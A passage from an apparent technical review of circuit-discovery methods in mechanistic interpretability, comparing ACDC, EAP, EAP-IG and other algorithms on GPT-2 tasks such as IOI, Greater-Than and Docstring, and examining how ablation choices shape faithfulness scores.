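The number of templates is less clear. *Beyond Patching* attributes its IOI data to the original study but lists seven templates, while that study had 15. Its labels ("fun", "argument", "working" and so on) match openings from the longer list, but none fits the sentences in which two people commute or find an object. If those sentences are missing, a score from this version doesn't cover them and gives the remaining templates more weight.

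Its corruption rule is also unclear. The example changes only the giver, from Lauren to Kristen, but the text describes a set of shuffled names like the original's. The two rules would give different scores, because only the second can reveal a part that merely represents the opening names.

Two of the papers ran ACDC, the discovery algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, on IOI in GPT-2 and reported accuracies more than 30 points apart. ACDC removes an edge if the effect of ablating it falls below a threshold. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports an average accuracy of 90.75% at a threshold of about 0.004, using values from corrupted prompts. *PAHQ* reports 54% at 0.001 and between 53% and 57% at 0.01. These thresholds lie on either side of 0.004, so the choice of threshold probably doesn't explain the gap. It is more likely that the two papers mean different things by accuracy. *PAHQ* gives no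 formula for it, and a stricter measure, which requires the right name to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, would produce lower figures from the same circuit.

The figures are even further apart for Docstring. ACDC reaches 14 to 17% on GPT-2 in *PAHQ*, while the circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* average 88% or more. The second paper used other algorithms and tests only whether "version" is more probable than "count", which guessing would get right half the time. Both papers also moved the task to GPT-2, which has MLP blocks. Heimersheim and Janiak published a circuit for a different network, so the heads in the new circuits can't be checked against it.

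Papers also define the tasks differently. *PAHQ* describes Docstring as writing documentation for 10,000 Python functions from various libraries, which is a much broader skill than naming the next argument. It describes Greater-Than as deciding which of two numbers is larger, with 2,000 pairs of varying length. It credits this task to a 2023 paper by Nanda and colleagues, but that paper studies modular addition. If these descriptions are accurate, these are new tasks under old names, and their scores could not be compared with those in other papers.

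That reading is probably wrong. The same appendix states that all three tasks come from Conmy and colleagues, and that the team converted the original token data to text and retokenized it for each model. *PAHQ* also scores its method by how well the selected edges match a reference circuit, and the published reference circuit for Greater-Than is for the year task. Most likely, the experiments used the familiar prompts and the appendix describes them badly. Even then, the conversion could change the task. A different tokenizer may not split 1732 into "17" and "32", and a one-token ending would then no longer be the natural continuation.

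The grammar and pronoun tasks have the least consistent names. Two papers use the name "BLiMP" for tasks that come from the same source but test different rules of grammar. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* covers reflexive pronouns ("herself" or "himself") and nouns that must match a word such as "these", while *Beyond Patching* covers verbs, with prompts such as "These students who loved the Borgias".

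*Beyond Patching* alone has three versions of the subject-verb agreement task. One adds up the probabilities of singular and plural forms from about 1,100 verb pairs, and another compares only "is" with "are". A circuit that affects just those two words could do well on the narrow version and poorly on the broad one. The narrow version also leaves out distracting nouns, so success on it is no evidence that the model can find the subject when another noun is closer to the verb.

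Even a single paper can expand the same task abbreviation in two ways. *Beyond Patching* expands "PP" as Person-Pronoun in its results and groups it with the gender tasks, but its appendix defines it as Person-Profession and gives the prompt "From an early age, Hegel aspired to become a", with "philosopher" as the answer. If the appendix is right, the paper's evidence for a "gendered coreference" family comes partly from a task about professions.

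## How are automatic circuit-finding methods compared on these tasks?

Researchers traced the IOI and Greater-Than circuits by choosing one patching experiment after another, which took expertise and a lot of time. Circuit discovery methods automate this search. Researchers usually test a method by running it on a task whose circuit people have already traced and counting how many parts of that circuit it selects.

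### ACDC: testing one edge at a time

ACDC starts from the model's full graph and removes edges, working backwards from the output. In the version that Conmy and colleagues recommend, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation.
2. Start at the output node and go through the edges that enter it.
3. Give one edge its corrupted value, leaving all previously removed edges corrupted as well.
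4. Measure how much further this moves the output from the full model's. If the increase is smaller than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
5. Move to the next node towards the input and repeat.

The distance in step 4 is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. Write G for the full model, H for the current subgraph and H′ for the subgraph without the edge. ACDC removes the edge if

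D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ

A larger τ therefore gives a smaller circuit.

Each decision depends on earlier removals, so ACDC can miss redundant heads. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and then keeps the other, because nothing can now replace it. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer with this structure, and ACDC found only one of the two heads. Neither of the two older methods they tested found both. The backup heads in the IOI circuit suggest that this kind of redundancy also matters in real models.

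The other drawback is that ACDC is slow. It needs a separate model run for every edge, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. One IOI search on a coarse version of the graph took eight minutes on an NVIDIA A100 processor, but some searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges took several hours. Larger models take longer because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, and each model run is also slower.

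### EAP and EAP-IG: estimating every patch at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of each patch without performing it. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied to edges a shortcut that Neel Nanda had proposed for activation patching. For an edge from a sender u to a receiver v, the score is

EAP(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL(s)

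Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the sender's outputs on the clean prompt s and on its corrupted partner. L is a loss, such as the negative logit difference, and its gradient ∇ᵥL(s) is the rate at which the loss changes with the receiver's input. Multiplying the change in the sender's output by this rate estimates the effect of the patch, assuming the rate stays constant between the clean and corrupted values.

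A receiver's input is the sum of its senders' outputs, so the same gradient can be used to score every edge that enters it. The method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass (the step that computes gradients) to score every edge in the model. Syed and colleagues averaged each edge's scores over pairs of prompts and kept the k edges with the largest absolute averages.

The assumption of a constant rate fails when the gradient is near zero at the clean prompt but not elsewhere. An attention head that already puts nearly all its weight on "Mary", for instance, barely responds to a slightly stronger signal, although it would respond a great deal if the signal disappeared. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, therefore averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts:

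EAP-IG(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1, …, m

The symbols z and z′ without a subscript are the token vectors that enter the model for the clean and corrupted prompts. The model runs on m blends of the two, the last of which is the clean prompt. With m = 1, the formula reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5, which makes the method about five times slower than EAP.

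To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a logit difference depends on two edges, A and B. Both carry 0 on the corrupted prompt. On the clean prompt, A carries 2 and B carries 1. Edge A adds 3 to the logit difference per unit up to a value of 1, and nothing beyond that. Edge B always adds 1 per unit. The clean logit difference is then 3 + 1 = 4. Patching A lowers it by 3, and patching B lowers it by 1.

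At the clean prompt, A is on the flat part of its curve, so its gradient is 0 and EAP gives it a score of 2 × 0 = 0. If A's value rises evenly along the blends, EAP-IG with five steps measures the slope at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slopes are 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 1.2, so EAP-IG gives A a score of 2 × 1.2 = 2.4.

| | Edge A | Edge B |
|---|---|---|
| Real effect of the patch | 3 | 1 |
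| EAP | 0 | 1 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 2.4 | 1 |

If only one edge could stay in the circuit, EAP would choose the wrong one.

EAP cannot use the KL divergence because, on the clean prompt, it would compare the unpatched model's output with itself. The divergence is then at its minimum, so every gradient is zero. EAP-IG avoids this because it computes most of its gradients on blended inputs.

Averaging does not make the scores accurate, however. Hanna and colleagues compared both methods with real patching on six tasks and found errors of similar size. But EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the real effects, and it was better at identifying the few dozen most important edges. A simpler variant, which averages only the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts, did about as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from measuring the slope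 somewhere other than the clean prompt, rather than from following the whole path. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which also accounts for how the slope changes.

### Learning a mask

Mask-learning methods give every component or edge a weight between 0 and 1 and train all the weights together. The training objective rewards an output close to the full model's and penalizes keeping too many parts. After training, the parts with the highest weights form the circuit. Conmy and colleagues adapted an older method of this kind, Subnetwork Probing, for comparison with ACDC.

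A more recent example is Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, whose method replaces part of each activation with noise:

ĥ = λh + (1 − λ)ε

Here h is the original activation, and ε is random noise with the same mean and spread as h over a batch of prompts. A weight λ near 1 keeps the activation mostly intact, while a weight near 0 replaces most of it with noise. Training adjusts the weights to pass as little information as possible while preserving the model's output distribution. The search therefore needs no corrupted prompts, although Bian and colleagues still used them to test the finished circuits.

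### Scoring a method against a human-made circuit

To compare such methods, Conmy and colleagues treated circuit discovery as a classification problem. Every edge in the model either belongs to the reference circuit or doesn't, and an algorithm either selects it or doesn't. This gives two rates:

- The true-positive rate is the share of reference edges that the algorithm selects.
- The false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it selects.

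Gradually loosening the threshold gives a series of larger and larger circuits, and plotting the two rates against each other gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 if the algorithm ranks every reference edge above all non-reference edges, and about 0.5 if it ranks edges at random.

ACDC's best-known result comes from a single point on such a curve. On Greater-Than, it selected 68 edges, all of them among the 262 in the human-made circuit, for a true-positive rate of only 26%. Those edges included all five types of component. On IOI, one ACDC circuit contained nine heads, all of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. In both cases ACDC found only part of the circuit, although *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes these results as the rediscovery of "complete circuits".

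A lower threshold on IOI gave a circuit with 443 edges. It included the negative name movers, which the nine-head circuit lacked, but also several heads outside the published circuit.

The AUC values show how much the outcome depends on the set-up. The table compares ACDC with Subnetwork Probing and with HISP, which ranks components by their gradients. Each method used either the KL divergence or the task's own score, such as the logit difference.

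| Task | Measure | ACDC | HISP | Subnetwork Probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.937 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.693 | 0.806 |
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.823 |
| Docstring | Task score | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.942 |
| Greater-Than | Task score | 0.461 | 0.706 | 0.812 |
| IOI | Task score | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.707 |

With the KL divergence, ACDC does best on all three tasks. With the task's own score, each of the three methods does best on one task. The circuit of 68 correct edges came from a run that used the task score. With that score, ACDC's AUC on Greater-Than is 0.461, though Conmy and colleagues joined the points on their curves pessimistically, so a value slightly below 0.5 does not necessarily mean worse than random. Ablating with zeros instead of corrupted values also lowered ACDC's AUC on IOI from 0.869 to 0.539.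 They concluded that the results varied too much to say which method was best in general.

A method can also have a high AUC and still find a poor circuit, because reference edges are so rare. In Greater-Than, a false-positive rate of 1% means more than 300 wrong edges, which is more than the whole reference circuit contains. Very large circuits that nobody would try to interpret also contribute to the AUC.

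Syed and colleagues used the same comparison to evaluate EAP later in 2023. EAP had the highest AUC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with the KL divergence had the highest on the third. This was a strong result for a method that needs three passes through the model instead of thousands.

EAP's success was also puzzling, since EAP is meant to approximate the patches that ACDC performs. Syed and colleagues checked the approximation on Docstring and found it poor. EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects (R² = 0.27) and tended to overestimate them, so its success can't be due to accurate estimates of what each patch does. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had selected matched the Docstring reference better than EAP alone, so the two methods may work best together.

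Bian and colleagues scored heads instead of edges. Their method, IBCircuit, matched the IOI reference better than ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and a gradient method, but it did worse than ACDC on Greater-Than. They suggest that Greater-Than is harder to learn because it has many right answers. This is only a guess, and it isn't obvious why the number of right answers would matter, since IBCircuit trains on the model's whole output distribution in both tasks and doesn't use a list of right answers.

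### Six algorithms on IOI in 2026

Seth and colleagues checked the main algorithms in their CircuitKIT library against 15 of the known IOI heads. They counted how many of these heads appeared among each algorithm's 15 highest-ranked nodes. They also measured faithfulness by replacing everything outside the circuit, once with corrupted values and once with zeros.

Two of the six algorithms are new here. EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that uses the model's gradients to choose its path between the prompts. CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the network, without using gradients or corrupted prompts.

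| Algorithm | Known heads found, of 15 | Faithfulness (corrupted values) | Faithfulness (zeros) | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 10 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 140 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 63 |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 3,322 |
| CD-T | 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 25 |

GPT-2 small has 156 nodes, counting heads and MLP blocks, so 15 random picks would include between one and two of the known heads on average. By this measure ACDC was hardly better than chance, although in 2023 it had produced a circuit of nine heads, all correct. Seth and colleagues attribute the low score to their own protocol. ACDC returns a set of edges whose size depends on the threshold, and they had to convert this set into a ranking of nodes with a fixed cut-off. The result is therefore weak evidence about ACDC's search, but it shows that the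 same algorithm can look excellent or useless on the same task depending on how its output is converted.

CD-T scored well on both faithfulness tests, although none of the known heads were among its top 15 nodes. Twelve of those nodes were MLP blocks, which the published IOI circuit doesn't cover, so a comparison with that circuit can't show whether they belong. The faithfulness tests also seem to cover more than the top 15 nodes, so some of the known heads may appear further down CD-T's ranking.

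The whole comparison uses one random seed and one circuit size, and Seth and colleagues do not claim that it ranks the algorithms in general.

### How reliable is the reference?

All of these scores rely on the human-made circuit being right. Conmy and colleagues themselves warned that published circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones.

On the docstring task, one apparent false positive turned out to be a real component. ACDC selected head 1.0, which was not among the eight heads Heimersheim and Janiak had originally tested, and they later added it to their circuit because it improved performance. Two of the eight heads turned out to be irrelevant on the prompts used, so an algorithm would have been right to omit them. Conmy and colleagues removed them from the reference circuit before scoring, but could do so only because someone had studied the circuit closely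 enough to notice.

A more serious problem is that the Docstring reference circuit tends to give a wrong argument name a higher logit than the correct one. When Conmy and colleagues ran it with everything outside it corrupted, its average logit difference was −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model. A 34-edge ACDC circuit that closely resembled it did equally badly, at −1.7, while a 98-edge ACDC circuit reached 0.32. ACDC's highest AUC on the three language tasks, 0.982, therefore measures agreement with a circuit that can't do the task.

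Turning a published circuit into a list of edges also requires choices that the original researchers never made. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as connections between classes of heads. Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in the next and added edges to and from the MLP blocks, which gave 1,041 edges. For Greater-Than, they left out many early connections from the original study because these would have made up more than half of the graph. Hanna and colleagues excluded MLP blocks when they scored against the IOI circuit. An edge that counts as correct in one paper can therefore be left out of the scoring in another.

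Even if the reference were complete, agreement with it would be weaker evidence than it appears. On IOI, ACDC patches in activations from the same kind of three-name prompt that Wang and colleagues had used. If this corruption hides part of the mechanism, the human search and the algorithm will both miss it and still agree. The researchers also overlap. Arthur Conmy is an author of the IOI, ACDC and EAP papers, and Stefan Heimersheim worked on both ACDC and the Docstring circuit. Conmy and colleagues recommend the KL divergence partly because it recovers the known circuits, so they used the same few circuits to choose the settings and to test the result.

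The comparison is still useful. An algorithm that picks 68 edges out of 32,000, all of them inside the 262-edge circuit that human researchers found, has clearly found some of what they found. But the match can't show that the algorithm would find the right circuit where the corrupted prompts are badly chosen. Syed and colleagues also point out that nobody can run this test on tasks that people don't yet understand.

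Counting shared parts also treats every part as equally important. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the human-made IOI circuit and found that its faithfulness was 0%, no better than an empty circuit. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%. A single missing edge can cause much of such a failure. In subject-verb agreement, EAP often missed the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP block, and its circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained about 1,000 edges.

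For this reason Hanna and colleagues prefer to compare methods by faithfulness, which needs no reference circuit but requires running the ablated model for every candidate circuit, the slowest step in their experiments on larger models. On this measure EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six tasks. But on IOI, the most popular test case, both did noticeably worse than real patching, which they approximate to save time, at least with the logit difference and the ablation that Hanna and colleagues chose. Their faithfulness levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits built from real patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

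## What does a faithfulness score measure?

Comparing methods by faithfulness removes the need for a human-made reference circuit, but the comparison then depends entirely on the score. Miller and colleagues re-measured three published circuits in 2024 and found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation could make the same circuit score much better or worse.

### Six choices behind one percentage

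They describe an ablation test in terms of six choices. The last column of the table shows the choices Wang and colleagues made when they measured 87% faithfulness for the IOI circuit.

| Choice | Main options | IOI's 87% |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, single neurons, learned features | Heads |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
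| Replacement value | Zeros, random noise, an average, the value from another prompt | Average over prompts with three names |
| Token positions | All positions, or those the circuit specifies | Those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | Corrupt a clean run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

Replacing a node's output changes the input to every later part of the model, while replacing an edge changes the input to only one of those parts. Replacing a single path is more precise, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing them all is often impractical.

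Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, including the IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and ACDC studies, and found that no two matched on all six choices. The IOI and ACDC evaluations differ on four of them.

Direction and set together give four different tests:

| | Change the circuit | Change everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt a clean run | The behaviour should disappear | The behaviour should survive |
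| Restore a corrupted run | The behaviour should return | The behaviour should stay absent |

Researchers have measured faithfulness either by restoring the circuit in a corrupted run or by corrupting everything else in a clean run. Restoring is the more lenient test because the clean signal from a restored head can also travel through parts outside the circuit. Corrupting those parts blocks those paths.

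Neither test shows whether the model needs the circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, but that other components may compensate when the circuit is removed. The paper therefore adds a score called "kill", which reaches 1 when patching the circuit alone does as much damage as patching every component under study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* calls a similar test "completeness", a term Wang and colleagues had used for a different comparison.

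Papers still measured faithfulness in different ways in 2026. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) resamples edges, reports KL divergence and accuracy separately, and compares each circuit with 100 random edge sets of the same size. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) replaces the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages, except at token positions it describes as essential. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero as the replacement value, which it calls arbitrary, and repeats its main experiments with averages.

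Some of these choices can subtly inflate a score. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests circuits made of MLP neurons. It leaves all attention heads and the first 16 layers intact, but sets the zero point of its scale by ablating every head and every neuron. A circuit with no neurons could therefore score above 0, because the heads and early layers would still be working.

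### Re-measuring the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of heads and specific connections between them, but they tested it by ablating heads. This left every connection between two circuit heads in place, including some outside the proposed circuit, such as those from the previous-token heads directly to the name movers. The 87% therefore measures a larger circuit than the one they proposed.

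When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the average score rose to nearly 150%. This is worse because the ideal is 100%. The isolated circuit now favors "Mary" over "John" far more strongly than GPT-2 small does, so the connections that the original test left in place must, on balance, weaken this effect. Miller and colleagues found this score especially worrying because, of all the variants, ablating edges at the specified positions comes closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed about the model.

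Replacing averages with values from single three-name prompts lowered the faithfulness scores, although the difference was not statistically significant for edges. Ablating at every token position, instead of only the positions that the circuit specifies, also lowered the scores.

The score also depended on the prompts. It was higher when the repeated name came first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") than when it came second, as in the usual example. It also rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average, and an average over about four prompts reproduced the published 87%. Miller and colleagues suspect that an average over so few prompts still contains information about particular names, which pushes the model towards particular wrong answers. They also found that the public IOI code divides the requested number of prompts among all the templates, leaving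 only a few for each, which probably explains the small number.

The Docstring circuit's score is at least as sensitive to how the ablation is done. Heimersheim and Janiak ablated nodes and found that the circuit ranked the right argument name first on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. When Conmy and colleagues ablated edges in what was meant to be the same circuit, it tended to favour a wrong name. Miller and colleagues found that the edge version did much better when ablated activations were replaced with averages than with resampled values. Keeping the circuit only at its specified token positions sharply lowered the score, the opposite of the effect in IOI. The drop suggests that the circuit also performs important computation at positions its description leaves out.

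### Averages and single prompts

Even with all six choices fixed, there are two ways to turn many prompts into one percentage. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then divided. One can also divide for each prompt and then average the ratios. An invented example with two prompts shows the difference:

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
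| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 137.5% |

The ratio of the averages is 2.5/2.5, or 100%, while the average of the ratios is 137.5%. The circuit is weaker than the model on one prompt and stronger on the other, and these errors cancel in the ratio of the averages.

For the IOI circuit, averaging the ratios gave substantially higher scores than the original method. Miller and colleagues consider averaging the ratios the more natural measure. They add that a reviewer of the IOI paper raised this point and that the reply to the reviewer was mistaken.

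But averaging the ratios also has a serious weakness. If the model barely prefers one name over the other, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can become enormous. A model difference of 0.01 and a circuit difference of 2 give a score of 20,000%, and a few such prompts can dominate the average. Small denominators probably explain the most extreme IOI results, in which some single prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent.

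Scores also varied widely among prompts that were not outliers. The middle half of scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and few prompts scored close to 100%. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have a low spread as well as a good average, and recommend reporting the worst cases too.

A simple fix is to average the absolute gap across prompts, so that positive and negative gaps can't cancel. In the invented example, the absolute gap is 1 on both prompts, or 40% of the model's average logit difference, so the circuit no longer appears to match the model perfectly. KL divergence also prevents this cancellation because it is never negative. Some papers, such as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, still use the ratio of averages.

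### Can a worse circuit get a better score?

A score that shifts with the method could still be useful if it ranked circuits in the right order. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* on fourteen tasks, using the published circuits for IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and Acronym and ten small models built to contain a known circuit. They made variants of each circuit by replacing between one part and 75% of its parts with the same number from outside the circuit, and generated 30 variants at each level of replacement where possible.

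Each circuit then received two scores on separate sets of 100 prompts. The first, F, is faithfulness, measured as the negative of the KL divergence from the full model. The second, Q, is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the model, including the model's mistakes. (For Greater-Than, Q is instead the share of predicted years that are later than the start year.) F was measured with resampled values, averages and zeros in turn, but Q always with resampled values. A pair of circuits B and W is misranked if

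Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

so that anyone choosing by faithfulness would pick the circuit that matches the model's answers less often. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs among the edited circuits.

| Task | Resampled values | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Docstring | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronym | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

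With zero ablation on the Greater-Than task, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness more often than the better one did, and its Q was on average 25.5 percentage points lower. But no ablation method was safest in every case. When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with its edited variants, faithfulness misranked 33.9% of the pairs under mean ablation and only 3.9% under zero ablation.

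Oddly, when IOI was tested with averages and 48 of the circuit's 963 edges were swapped, 25 of the 30 variants had a better faithfulness score than the original but a lower Q. The edge ablations by Miller and colleagues suggest a possible reason. If the published circuit boosts the right name too much when its edges are tested with averages, random damage could bring its output closer to the model's. The logit difference results fit this explanation. A larger logit difference always counted as better in this experiment, so overshooting was not penalized, and only 9 of the 180 variants were misranked against the original, compared with 61 for the KL divergence.

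Discovery algorithms also produced misranked pairs. Geng and colleagues ran four of them 30 times on each task and compared circuits of equal size from the same algorithm. On the four language-model tasks, with resampled values, the KL divergence misranked 15.9% of pairs for EAP, 24.4% for EAP-IG, 20.6% for ACDC and 13.2% for Edge-SP, an edge-based version of Subnetwork Probing. Changing the metric made little difference overall, with pooled rates of 18.0% for the KL divergence, 16.4% for the logit difference and 17.6% for the probability difference.

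One proposed explanation for misleading faithfulness scores is "context distortion". Ablating everything outside a circuit gives the remaining parts inputs that never occur in the intact model. A circuit may score well because it works on these artificial inputs, even if another circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better.

To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs from the discovery experiments. For each pair, they chose some of the nodes that were receiving replaced inputs and restored those inputs to the intact model's values for the same prompt. They tried ten such selections at each of five sizes, from 80% of the affected nodes down to 5%. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one selection reversed the ranking and did so again on the held-out prompts. In 60 cases, a selection of the smallest size was enough, typically one node with 17 restored inputs.

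### How strong is the evidence for misranking?

Q is itself the result of an ablation. The Greater-Than figure of 53.4% shows that ranking circuits with zeros often gives a different order from ranking them with resampled values, but the order from zeros is wrong only if resampling is the right standard. When both scores use resampled values, the circuits run in the same kind of distorted context each time, and the misranking rate on Greater-Than is only 4.4%.

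KL divergence and answer agreement can also differ when nothing is wrong, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. A circuit that reverses these figures gives a different answer, yet its KL divergence from the model is only 0.0008. A circuit that gives "Mary" 90% agrees with the model's answer, but its KL divergence is 0.49. It isn't obvious that the second circuit is better.

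Most of the losses among discovered circuits were small. On IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, Q comes from three resampled runs for each of 100 prompts, so one answer changes Q by a third of a percentage point. The median loss among misranked pairs on the four language-model tasks was 0.67 points, equivalent to two answers in 300. Of the 5,316 pairs compared with resampled values, only 36 were misranked with a loss of five points or more. Large losses were much more common among the edited circuits tested with zeros, where 10,607 of the 16,234 misranked pairs had losses of at least five points.

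The restoration experiment has no control group. Geng and colleagues selected cases in which the ranking was wrong and tried up to 50 times to reverse each one. They did not check how often the same procedure would turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. If it did so nearly as often, the 96 reversals would show that rankings are fragile, but not that the intact signals had corrected them. Success on held-out prompts rules out a fluke of the search prompts, but doesn't answer this objection.

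The study's IOI prompts all used one order of names, which is a limitation because Miller and colleagues found that the order affects the score. The published Docstring circuit agreed with its model on only 34% of answers, so it is a poor standard for that task. The study is also a single preprint from October 2026.

Even a perfect Q would not show that a circuit works the way the model does. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives the example of sorting, where many algorithms put a list in the same order by different steps. The paper discusses simplified replacements for model components, but the same reasoning applies to a circuit running on artificial inputs. The safest conclusion from Geng and colleagues is that faithfulness is a poor way to choose between similar circuits, and that a ranking obtained with zero ablation may not hold under another kind of ablation.

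### Is the ablation part of the task?

Miller and colleagues interpret these disagreements as a sign that the ablation helps define the task, so two different circuits can both be right. Ablating with an average over IOI prompts preserves what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to select the right name. Ablating with zeros removes this shared information, so the circuit must also determine that a name is needed. They support this interpretation with small models compiled from known programs, in which the correct circuit depends on the ablation.

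A commenter corrected the wording of Miller and colleagues' blog post, and they agreed: replacing activations with averages over ordinary web text would also remove what IOI prompts have in common. The prompts used to compute an average therefore matter as much as the choice to use averages instead of zeros.

This reading explains a result for a third circuit, which recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When everything is replaced by averages, the model is right about a third of the time, the rate expected by chance. When the replacements are resampled from another prompt, it is never right, because that prompt always names an athlete from a different sport. Averaging tests whether the circuit can supply the answer when the rest of the model is uninformative, while resampling tests whether it can do so when the rest of the model carries evidence for a wrong answer.

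*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained so that most of their weights are zero. In early experiments, activation patching made good scores much easier to get, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying. Replacing activations with their averages led to much more complete circuits. Paired prompts have a lot in common, so a circuit tested by patching between them has less to explain.

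Other differences are unrelated to the task. An average over four prompts is meant to remove the same information as an average over a hundred, but it does so badly. The order of averaging changes only the arithmetic. Ablating nodes instead of edges tests a different circuit, so Miller and colleagues recommend edge ablations for circuits specified by their edges.

Zero ablation is a harder case because it can cause damage unrelated to any task. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a hypothetical model in which node A alone computes the answer, while two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel out. A proposed circuit contains A and the +1 node. Zero ablation removes the −1, so the output is wrong and the circuit fails completely. Resampling replaces the −1 with another −1, so the same circuit scores perfectly. Counting the cancellation of the +1 as part of the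 task under zero ablation would not help explain how the model finds the answer.

Something similar may happen in real models. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that circuits needed more components to perform well when the outputs of the removed components were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with averages. The extra components might work out something general, such as what kind of word comes next, or they might only keep the inputs of later layers within their normal range. A faithfulness score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

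*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) tries to limit such damage by replacing each activation with the constant that minimises the model's loss. Any other constant removes the same information, so any extra loss it causes must come from a poor choice of value. This gives a reason to prefer some replacement values to others for the same task, which the constructive reading alone doesn't provide. But the best constant also favours the circuit most, so a good score is easier to get.

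Under the constructive reading, researchers could dismiss every bad score as a test of some other task, and then no score would count against a circuit. To prevent this, they would need to choose the ablation, and say what it leaves available to the circuit, before seeing the result.

A result that holds under several kinds of ablation depends less on the choice of replacement values. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. When the heads responsible were replaced with zeros, averages or values matched to each prompt, the model always gave the ordinary sum. In the athlete study, ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with both averages and resampled values. Both experiments replaced only the parts under study. A faithfulness test replaces nearly everything outside the circuit, so the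 replacement values influence the result far more.

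## Can models with a known circuit show which method is right?

When two kinds of ablation rank the same circuits differently, researchers can't check the rankings against GPT-2's true circuit, because nobody knows it. Some have therefore chosen a mechanism first and then made a network that implements it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists two ways to do this: compiling a program into a network's weights, or forcing a network to follow a given mechanism while it trains.

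### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An operation that treats each position separately becomes an MLP block, and one that selects positions and averages a value over them becomes an attention head.

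Their main example outputs, at every position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The program has three lines:

1. Mark each position with 1 if its character is "x", and with 0 otherwise.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

The first MLP block carries out line 1. The head in the second attention layer carries out lines 2 and 3, using its queries and keys to select positions and its values to carry the marks. The first attention layer and the second MLP block do nothing, and are there only because the architecture alternates between the two types. For the string "xacx", the network computes:

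| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark, from the first MLP block | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Proportion, from the second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

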